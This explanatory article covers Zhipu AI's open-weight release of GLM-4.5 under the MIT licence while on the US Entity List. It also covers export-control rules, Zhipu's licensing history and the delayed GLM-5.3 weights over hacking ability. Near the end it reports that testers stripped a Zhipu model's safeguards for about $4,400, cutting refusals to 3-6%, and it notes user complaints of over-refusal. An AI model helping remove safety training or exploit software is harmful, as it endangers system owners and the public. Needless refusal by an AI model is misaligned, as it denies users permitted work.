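# Zhipu AI's open release of GLM-4.5 while on the US Entity List

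## What Zhipu released in July 2025

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. On 28 July 2025 it released its newest model, GLM-4.5, in two sizes. GLM stands for General Language Model, the name of the model family. Anyone can download, alter and resell both versions under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences in common use. Zhipu had been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, since January 2025.

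Professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019 as a spin-out from their research. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Zhipu's investors include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, several sovereign wealth funds, and Prosperity7 Ventures, owned by the oil company Saudi Aramco. At the time of the release, Zhipu had more than 800 staff and a valuation above $5 billion.

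In China the company is called Zhipu, short for Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology. Abroad it called itself Zhipu AI until 2025 and has since used Z.ai. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under another name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, reported that the offering raised over HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million) and valued the company at about HK$51 billion. By mid-July the shares had risen more than 1,100%, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's market value had at times passed HK$1 trillion.

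### Weights and the MIT licence

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Most American laboratories keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, so customers send text to the company's computers and get text back. Zhipu sells access too, but it also released the weights of GLM-4.5.

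GLM-4.5 is an open-weight model released with some of its code, though Zhipu and much of the press call it open source. Anyone may download the weights, run the model and modify it. "Open source" in the fuller sense would also require the training data and training code. These are the equivalent of an ordinary program's source code, which lets a programmer rebuild the program from scratch and see why it behaves as it does. Weights alone don't let anyone rebuild a model or see what it was trained on.

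The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy of GLM-4.5 use, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, free of charge, provided they include the copyright notice and licence text in every copy or substantial part. It also disclaims all warranty and liability. It doesn't cap users or revenue, prohibit particular uses or countries, or require anyone to share improvements, so a company may build a closed product on GLM-4.5 without paying Zhipu, as long as it includes the notice and licence text.

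The licence has no expiry date and no clause for withdrawing the permission. It does not use the word "irrevocable", as some longer licences do, and a lawyer might argue that the permission can therefore be revoked. This hardly matters in practice. Zhipu could delete its own download pages and release its next model on stricter terms, but neither step would affect copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy may pass it on. The model card, *GLM-4.5*, which is the page that accompanies the download, at one point showed 114,639 downloads in a month for the larger model alone.

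### What was in the release

Zhipu posted the weights on Hugging Face, the American site where most open models appear, and on ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart run by Alibaba. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the release that day, listed three models in his blog entry *GLM-4.5* (2025): GLM-4.5-Base, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air. The model card lists six downloadable versions, because the smaller Air also has a base version and the two finished models each come in a compressed format. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, so it mainly interests people who want to do that training themselves. Users can have the finished models answer at once or write out a chain of reasoning first.

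GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters (used here to mean weights), and GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion. Both models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). In most layers, many small blocks of calculation, called experts, replace one big block, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each of these layers in GLM-4.5 has 160 experts. The router selects 8 per token, and one further expert processes every token. Processing a token therefore involves 32 billion parameters in GLM-4.5, about 9% of the total, and 12 billion in Air. This saves computing time but not memory, since the next token may need any of the other experts.

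Zhipu charged people who didn't run the model themselves $0.60 per million tokens of input and $2.20 per million of output, or $0.20 and $1.10 for Air. *GLM-4.5, an Open, Agentic Contender*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists these prices at launch, and a 2026 version of Zhipu's price list, *Pricing*, lists the same ones. The company's press release advertised prices "as low as" $0.11 and $0.28, which match the rates quoted in China, 0.8 and 2 yuan, converted into dollars.

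Zhipu did not publish the training data, and DeepLearning.AI's article lists the specific datasets as undisclosed. The six downloads also exclude the faster variants that Zhipu sells as GLM-4.5-X and AirX, and the free GLM-4.5-Flash, all described in the company's documentation, *GLM-4.5*. Zhipu did release code for running the models, a toolkit for repeating its tests, and slime, the software it had used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Outsiders can therefore study and reuse a good part of the method, but without the training data they cannot rebuild GLM-4.5 or check what it was trained on.

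### How Zhipu trained it

*GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), a technical report that Zhipu and Tsinghua University published jointly in August, gives the fullest account of the training. The team trained the model on 23 trillion tokens. Most of the documents were English and Chinese web pages, and the rest included social media, books, papers and code repositories. The team sorted the web pages by quality, discarded the lowest group and trained on the top group more than three times. It treated code similarly, in three tiers. The report describes the kinds of material and the filtering but names few specific datasets.

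Training began with general text, then used a mix with more code, mathematics and science. The next phase, which the team calls mid-training, used smaller, more specialised datasets. The sets were whole code repositories, to teach the model how files depend on one another; worked reasoning generated by another model; and long documents together with synthetic records of software agents carrying out tasks. Over these stages, the longest passage the model could take in grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

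The later training was less usual. The team trained three specialist models, one for reasoning, one for agent work (using tools, searching the web, fixing software) and one for general conversation. It then trained a single model to reproduce millions of sample answers from the specialists, a procedure known as distillation. Some samples included the reasoning and others left it out, which gave the finished model its two modes.

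Zhipu trained the specialists largely through reinforcement learning. For a given problem *x*, the model produces a group of attempts, each attempt *y* receives a reward *r(x, y)*, and training favours attempts according to how far they beat the group's average, *r(x, y) − r̄(x)*. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing, so the choice of problems matters a good deal. In trials on a smaller model, the team found that progress stalled on moderately hard problems and resumed after a switch to very hard ones, which the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. The reward for coding tasks came from running software tests, and the reward for web searches depended on whether the final answer was right. An agent that called a tool in the wrong format received a reward of zero.

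### Third place

Zhipu's headline claim was GLM-4.5's rank among 13 models, based on scores it averaged over 12 public tests of reasoning, coding and agent work. GLM-4.5 came third with 63.2, behind OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and Air came sixth with 59.8. The press release, *Z.ai Releases GLM-4.5* (2025), initially put GLM-4.5 second. The company corrected the release the same day but still listed the model second in its documentation.

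The average hides an uneven record. GLM-4.5 did best as an agent, where only o3 had a higher average. In coding it came third, behind two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the seven reasoning tests, though, at least five models beat it, among them two from Chinese rivals that had also released their weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. Some of the individual scores:

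| Test | What it measures | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | competition mathematics | 91.0 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 14.4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 64.2 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 26.4 | 21.3 | 49.7 | 18.8 |

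These are the company's own measurements. Willison had seen no independent ones on release day, and he noticed that the open models in the comparison were all Chinese, with none from Meta or France's Mistral. Zhipu also published a comparison that GLM-4.5 lost. Human experts worked through 52 programming tasks with GLM-4.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.5 won 40.4% of the comparisons, tied 9.6% and lost 50.0%. It beat Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 53.9%. The complete transcripts are public, so anyone can check the judging.

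The safety testing in the technical report is thin by comparison. On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, GLM-4.5 scored 89.9, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The test measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, so it is poor evidence of what the model will do when someone asks for help with a crime. It also provides no evidence about copies that other people have retrained.

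This describes the summer of 2025, and later models are much stronger than GLM-4.5. By February 2026, Zhipu was reporting in *GLM-5* (2026) a significant improvement over GLM-4.7, which is two versions newer than GLM-4.5. The stronger GLM-5.2 followed in June.

### Who could run it without Zhipu

A licence to run a model is worth little to someone whose computer cannot hold it. The memory a model needs is, to a first approximation, the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Zhipu published the finished models in two formats, BF16, which takes two bytes per parameter, and FP8, which takes one and gives up some precision. For GLM-4.5 that makes

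355 billion × 2 bytes = 710 gigabytes, or 355 billion × 1 byte = 355 gigabytes.

The same calculation for Air gives 212 and 106 gigabytes. Hugging Face's collection page, *GLM-4.5*, lists 358 billion parameters for GLM-4.5 and 110 billion for Air. The technical report's counts exclude the tables that turn words into numbers and back, which probably explains the difference. Using the higher counts barely changes the results. The table compares these figures with the smallest configurations on Zhipu's model card. The H100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips with 80 and 141 gigabytes of memory, respectively.

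| Model and format | Memory for the weights | Chips, according to Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, two bytes | 710 GB | 16 H100 or 8 H200 |
| GLM-4.5, one byte | 355 GB | 8 H100 or 4 H200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, two bytes | 212 GB | 4 H100 or 2 H200 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, one byte | 106 GB | 2 H100 or 1 H200 |

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the full model at two bytes per parameter but more than enough at one. The chips need the spare memory to store intermediate results for the text they are processing. For passages of the full 128,000 tokens, Zhipu doubles every figure in the last column.

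At one byte per parameter, GLM-4.5 fits on a single eight-chip server, which a university department or mid-sized company can own or rent by the hour. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai releases cost-efficient GLM-4.5 reasoning model* (2025) cites a CNBC report that eight H20s are enough. The H20 is a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia was selling in China, and eight of them have 768 gigabytes of memory. Those without a server can use DeepInfra, a hosting company that competes with Zhipu. Its page *GLM-4.5* lists the one-byte version at $0.60 and $2.20 per million tokens, the same prices Zhipu charges.

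Air is small enough to run on some personal computers. Enthusiasts soon compressed it further, to four bits per parameter, reducing the weights to about 53 gigabytes. Willison pointed to a video of this version running on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, at a time when the cheapest such desktop cost around $3,500. He then ran a three-bit version on his own two-and-a-half-year-old laptop, using 48 gigabytes of memory.

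Retraining takes more hardware. Light fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, needs 16 H100s for GLM-4.5 and 4 for Air. Zhipu lists 128 H20s, or sixteen servers, for retraining all of GLM-4.5's weights, and 32 for Air's. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though a hobbyist could not. Neither kind of retraining requires Zhipu's permission or its machines.

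## What the Entity List forbids and what it leaves free

The Entity List controls what people send to Zhipu but not what they receive from it. In July 2025 an American needed a licence to ship the company a laptop but could download GLM-4.5 without one. Zhipu could therefore put its best model on an American website while under US export restrictions.

### The rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps the Entity List under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It added Zhipu through a rule in the Federal Register (2025) that took effect on 16 January 2025. The rule names ten Zhipu companies, the parent and nine related ones. Five of the nine are in Beijing, and the others are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

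BIS justified the listing in one sentence, on the ground that the ten companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no military customer, contract or project. Its announcement the day before, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), gave the same reason in nearly the same words and added no evidence. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis". The legal standard for a listing is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but BIS does not have to publish those facts, and in January 2025 outsiders could not check either side's statement.

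The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep Zhipu on the list. Still, the rule that added Zhipu also removed three Indian atomic-energy bodies, partly to help energy cooperation with India.

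Anyone sending a listed Zhipu company an "item subject to the EAR" needs a licence. The phrase covers goods, software and technology over which the United States claims export jurisdiction. These include nearly everything inside the country, American products wherever they are, and some foreign products with American parts or technology. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even ordinary goods that most foreign buyers can get without a licence are covered. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so it will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

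### Footnote 4

Some commentators say Zhipu's entry carries "Footnote 4". For a company with that footnote, "items subject to the EAR" also includes foreign-made goods that meet the test in section 734.9(e)(2), broadly those that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan on American machines can then require a US licence even if it contains no American parts.

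Zhipu's entries in the published rule do not have footnote 4. All ten refer only to section 744.11, the general provision on listed companies. The next rule in the same day's Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), does apply the footnote, to 16 companies connected with the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Each of their entries has a superscript 4 and a reference to section 734.9(e)(2), and the bureau explains in the text why it chose the designation.

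Two months later, BIS also gave the footnote to an AI developer when it listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. BIS gave a more specific reason for that listing, stating that the academy had sought American items and had developed AI models and chips for defence purposes (Federal Register, 2025). The commentary is therefore wrong about the rule that listed Zhipu. To add the footnote to Zhipu's entries later, the committee would have to vote unanimously for the change, and BIS would have to publish it.

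The mistake matters less for the best AI chips than for other hardware, because a separate provision, section 734.9(h), already extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad. Footnote 4 would mainly affect less advanced foreign-made components.

### Six transactions

The table shows how the rules, as of early December 2026, apply to six things an American company or engineer might do. All the provisions are sections of the EAR.

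| Transaction | Is a licence needed? | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Zhipu an AI chip | Yes, with a presumption of denial | 744.11, 742.6 |
| Renting Zhipu chips in a US data centre | Generally not for the computing time, but the limits are unsettled | 734.13, 744.6, 744.24 |
| Downloading GLM-4.5 in the United States | No | 734.13 |
| Hosting the weights on a US site | No, if they are public | 734.3(b)(3), 734.7 |
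| Sending Zhipu unpublished code | Yes, with a presumption of denial | 734.13, 744.11 |
| Paying to use Zhipu's models | No for the payment, possibly for the data sent | 734.13, 744.11 |

Two controls restrict the sale of chips to Zhipu. The Entity List requires a licence because the buyer is Zhipu, and the general chip controls require one for advanced AI chips because the buyer is in China. BIS relaxed the general controls in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which lets some chips go to China under conditions. According to the Federal Register text, one condition is that the end-user controls do not prohibit the sale, so the relaxation does not lift the restriction on Zhipu.

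The EAR governs the movement of goods, software and technology. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS has taken the view that selling cloud computing time is not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware or software. But section 744.6 bars Americans from supporting certain military-intelligence and weapons work, and in May 2025 BIS warned that renting out chips for AI training could fall under such controls if the provider knew the training was for such work. A provider that rented chips to a company listed for military reasons would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

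BIS tightened the position on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, describes a new section, 744.24. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other places. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100 this gives about

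990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, so 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is enough to run about 95 copies of GLM-4.5 in its compressed format, at eight chips per copy. Networked data centres count as one. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue the service.

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it affects Zhipu and its unlisted Chinese rivals alike. It targets data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to data centres "in third countries", and the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes controls on certain foreign data centre activities. Under the EAR, delivering a chip from one American address to another is not an export, a re-export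 or a transfer within a foreign country. On that reading, Zhipu could still rent a large cluster in Virginia, but the chips for the same cluster in Japan would need a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the rule.

A company that downloads GLM-4.5's weights needs no licence from BIS to use them. Section 734.13 defines an export as sending something out of the United States, and a download brings the weights in. Zhipu receives no American goods or technology in return. The company would need a licence to send its unpublished improvements back to Zhipu.

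**Hosting the weights.** A foreign file can become subject to the EAR when it is stored on a server in the United States, but the regulations make an exception for published material. Section 734.7 treats software or technology as "published" when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. GLM-4.5, released under the MIT licence, clearly meets this definition, so Hugging Face can serve the files to anyone, including Zhipu's own staff.

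The United States has controlled model weights themselves only briefly, and never in practice. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a category for the weights of certain advanced models. The category applied to closed weights, as the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* makes clear, so it would not have covered GLM-4.5. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. Some doubt remains about whether weights count as published when their licence restricts hosting or resale. A lawyer could argue that a model under the GLM-5.3 License is not fully published because the licence provides for a review of the largest hosts.

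An engineer who emails Zhipu a private program for speeding up training is exporting software to a listed company and needs a licence, even if the program is ordinary. If the engineer first posts the program in a public repository for anyone to use, it normally falls outside the EAR, apart from special rules for some encryption software. Americans can likewise contribute publicly to slime, Zhipu's reinforcement learning software, but private technical help with that code is riskier.

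The Entity List does not freeze assets or prohibit payments, so an American may buy access to models that run on Zhipu's machines. A question about a holiday contains no controlled technology, but a programmer who asks the model to repair a company's private source code sends that code to Zhipu. Read literally, the rules require a licence for this. This matters in practice because Zhipu sells its models heavily to programmers, though it is less clear how BIS would enforce the requirement.

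The answer may also depend on which Zhipu company the customer deals with. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the list. It then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then the restrictions do not automatically apply to a Zhipu subsidiary that BIS has not named, but an exporter still may not use such a subsidiary to get goods to the companies on the list.

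### How much the listing has hurt Zhipu

Zhipu said in January 2025 that the listing would have no material effect on its business. Its sales and fundraising since then support that claim. The claim is harder to accept for chips, although most of Zhipu's trouble with them comes from controls that apply to every Chinese company.

Those controls date from October 2022, more than two years before the listing. By January 2025 Zhipu already could not buy an H100 without a licence that BIS was unlikely to grant. The listing also took away the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the general controls. Other Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a licence until April 2025, when Washington began requiring one for them too, so the listing put Zhipu at a clear disadvantage for those three months.

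The disadvantage returned when the US relaxed its chip export rules in January 2026. Unlisted Chinese companies could now hope for licences for chips as good as Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, but Zhipu could not. Nor could it rent the chips from a Chinese company with a licence, because the conditions require buyers to screen out remote users who are "prohibited part 744 parties", and part 744 of the export regulations contains the Entity List. This is the effect on Zhipu most clearly caused by the listing, and its size depends on how many such chips reach China.

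The prospectus for Zhipu's January 2026 share sale helps explain why the company could keep operating. In 2024, Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan, lost nearly 3 billion, and spent about 2.2 billion on research and development, most of it on computing services. A company that rents computing power can use chips that someone else bought, sometimes before the restrictions, and until late 2026 US rules restricted renting much less than buying. In the prospectus, Zhipu also warns investors about US export controls, a more cautious position than it took in its statement a year earlier.

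Zhipu has made its models work on Chinese hardware. It adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei, whose Ascend line is the main Chinese rival to Nvidia. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on Ascend chips. This is good evidence that Zhipu can serve customers without Nvidia. It is weaker evidence that Zhipu can train a flagship language model without Nvidia, because training an image generator is a much smaller job. The work also doesn't show that the listing forced Zhipu to use Chinese chips, since unlisted Chinese developers have done the same with Beijing's encouragement.

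Zhipu was still short of computing power when it released GLM-5 in February 2026. It told users that its chips were running at their limit, and it raised the price of its coding subscription. Rapid growth in demand would cause the same shortage at a company under no export restrictions, so the shortage does not show how much the listing affected Zhipu.

Zhipu has found it easier to raise money. It floated in Hong Kong a year after BIS put it on the Entity List, and in September 2026 it secured financing of about $5 billion, more than eight times what the flotation had raised. The Entity List does not forbid anyone to buy the company's shares. Separate Treasury rules restrict American investment in Chinese AI, whether or not a company is on the list. Investors evidently did not think that being on the list would ruin Zhipu. The company can use their money to rent more computing and buy more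 Chinese chips, but suppliers still need a licence from BIS to send it goods covered by the Entity List restrictions.

### American users and the House report

Lawmakers in Washington have since turned their attention to users of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published the results of a seven-month inquiry in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, and warned that American business was becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models.

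The Entity List has little to do with companies' use of Chinese models, as Airbnb's and DoorDash's answers to the committees show. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reports that both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. DoorDash had nevertheless deployed 25 Chinese model families. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

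Although Zhipu was not among the four developers that the chairmen named as examples when they announced the inquiry in April, the foreword to the resulting report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), identifies it as a company on the Entity List and singles out its newest open-weight model for its ability to break into computer systems. The foreword cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, that no open-weight model released up to then was more capable of this. According to a news site's summary of the report, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), testers removed the model's safeguards at an estimated cost of $4,400, cutting the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

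An annex deals with Zhipu and the Chinese military. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the People's Liberation Army visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed. The report also cites an October 2024 procurement notice for GLM models on a military office network.

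This is more evidence than BIS offered publicly when it listed Zhipu, and the notice predates the listing by three months. It still falls short of proving the stated ground for the listing. The notice shows what the military wanted to buy, and a buyer can run an open-weight model without its developer's help. The visits could be stronger evidence, but the latest came long after BIS made its decision.

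The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. According to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, with narrow waivers, and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. If the federal bar were adopted, a contractor could lose the right to use GLM-4.5 on a government job even if it ran the model on its own machines and never dealt with Zhipu. Private companies outside those areas could keep using the model.

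Such a bar would be hard to enforce without knowing which model a product is built on. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the original. The chairmen therefore also want a standard for recording where a model comes from, so that buyers can tell when a product with an American name is built on a Chinese model.

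## How GLM licences and release timing changed

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 during its most open period, from July 2025 to February 2026, when it published each new flagship (its strongest general model at the time) on launch day under the MIT licence. Before 2025, the company attached conditions to the weights it published and withheld most of its largest models. Since February 2026, paying subscribers have had each flagship first, and since August 2026 the licence has included an extra condition for the largest hosting companies.

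The table's last column shows the number of days from when customers could first use a model under its own name to when anyone could download its weights.

| Model | First access | Licence for the weights | Days to public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | custom, non-commercial research only | 0, on application |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | custom, commercial use allowed later | 0 |
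| ChatGLM2-6B | June 2023 | custom, commercial use after registration | 0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | October 2023 | custom, commercial use after registration | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | custom, with labelling and naming rules | 0 |
| GLM-4-0414 series | April 2025 | MIT | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | MIT | 0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | MIT | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | MIT | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | MIT | 0 |
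| GLM-5.1 | late March 2026 | MIT | about 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | MIT | a few |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 License | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 August 2026 | MIT | 0 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | none announced | no weights by 5 December |

### From research use to MIT

Zhipu and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model, in August 2022. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence let them use the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It prohibited military and illegal uses, and any act that might "undermine China's national security and national unity". Zhipu could revoke the permission.

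The ChatGLM models that followed in 2023 were far smaller, at about 6 billion parameters, and ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The initial licence for ChatGLM-6B again excluded commercial use. That summer Zhipu let businesses use it and ChatGLM2-6B for free if they registered through an online form. The licence for GLM-4-9B, released in June 2024, kept the registration requirement and the ban on military use. It also required products built on the model to display the words "Built with glm-4", and any new model trained from it to have a name beginning with "glm-4".

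Zhipu dropped all of these conditions in April 2025 with the GLM-4-0414 series, whose 9- and 32-billion-parameter models carry the MIT licence. Competition is a more likely reason for the change than Zhipu's addition to the US Entity List three months earlier. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a newsletter survey of open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace the spread of permissive licences among Chinese developers in 2025 to DeepSeek, which had adopted MIT for its R1 model that January. The dropped conditions included the ban on military use, but that ban had bound only outside users, so its removal is not evidence about Zhipu's own dealings with the Chinese military.

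### What Zhipu kept closed

Zhipu was less open than a list of its published models suggests. For most of the three years between GLM-130B and GLM-4.5, it released the weights of only its small models and sold access to the large ones. It never published the weights of GLM-4, its flagship of January 2024, or of GLM-4-Plus, which replaced it that August. The open model from that generation was GLM-4-9B, which was much smaller.

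Zhipu continued to keep some models closed after GLM-4.5. In spring 2026 it released GLM-5-Turbo, a version of GLM-5 tuned for software agents, and GLM-5V-Turbo, which also handles images. Both were available only through Zhipu's own service, as were the faster variants of GLM-4.5. These are side models, though, and Zhipu eventually released every numbered flagship from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3 openly.

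The delays began with GLM-5.1. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan, Zhipu's monthly package for programmers, had the model from late March 2026. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reported the open release on 8 April, and TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) confirms the MIT licence. GLM-5.2 had a similar but shorter delay. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Zhipu launched it one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's best models, which puts the launch on 13 June. Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* reported that the weights were not yet out when trading opened on the Monday. They were due later that week. Zhipu's model card, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, describes the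 MIT licence as having "no regional limits".

Both gaps predate the security warning that came with GLM-5.3. A few days or weeks of exclusive access give programmers a reason to subscribe, so a delay in releasing the weights doesn't by itself show that anyone was testing their safety.

### Fourteen days in August

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Zhipu said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

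The surprise was one of degree. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the account of *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, the company had aimed at discovering flaws, and the skill of exploiting them grew further than its designers had planned. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the change came from the later stages of training. The published scores were:

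| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic Fable 5 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws, %) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws, %) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved, 2 h / 6 h) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 36 / 70 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

GLM-5.3 led on finding flaws but trailed the two American models by a wide margin on exploiting them. The Italian technology company noze explains in its *GLM-5.3* that the hours in the last row are not clock time, because Zhipu rescaled them by how fast each model produces text. Zhipu's footnote covers its own runs of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, so the American figures in that row probably come from elsewhere and the comparison with them is rougher.

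Zhipu held back the weights but still sold access to the model. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that Coding Plan subscribers could use it from launch day. The API, which lets other companies' programs call the model, opened on 19 August, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Zhipu can watch for abuse and close accounts when the model runs on its own machines, but it loses that power when it publishes the weights.

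Some of the security work belongs to the months before the launch. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, describes tests that Zhipu had run since GLM-5.2 with Tsinghua and more than ten security teams, among them Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity. (Axios describes the same thousand or so as critical and high, which is a stronger claim.)

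During the two-week delay, Zhipu gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments and evaluated it with them. Further details are hard to find. None of the 16 benchmarks in the model card measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, and the German site KIberblick concluded in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

Reports disagree about when Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights. Zhipu created the model's Hugging Face repository on 25 August, and noze takes this as the release date, three days before the deadline. KIberblick reported on 29 August that the weights had been public since the 28th, and the outside developer Unsloth's first compressed versions also date from the 28th. DeepLearning.AI's article supports the later date, because it mentions the 27 August release of GLM-5.3-Flash but still lists the GLM-5.3 weights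 as due. Zhipu most likely created the repository privately on the 25th and made it public on the 28th, the promised deadline, 14 days after the launch.

The refusals GLM-5.3 learned in training survived the release because they are part of its weights, and some early users complained that it refused more than GLM-5.2 had. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, as the testers cited in the House report did for a few thousand dollars. Account checks, monitoring and partner-only access apply only on Zhipu's machines, and the company acknowledged at the launch that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

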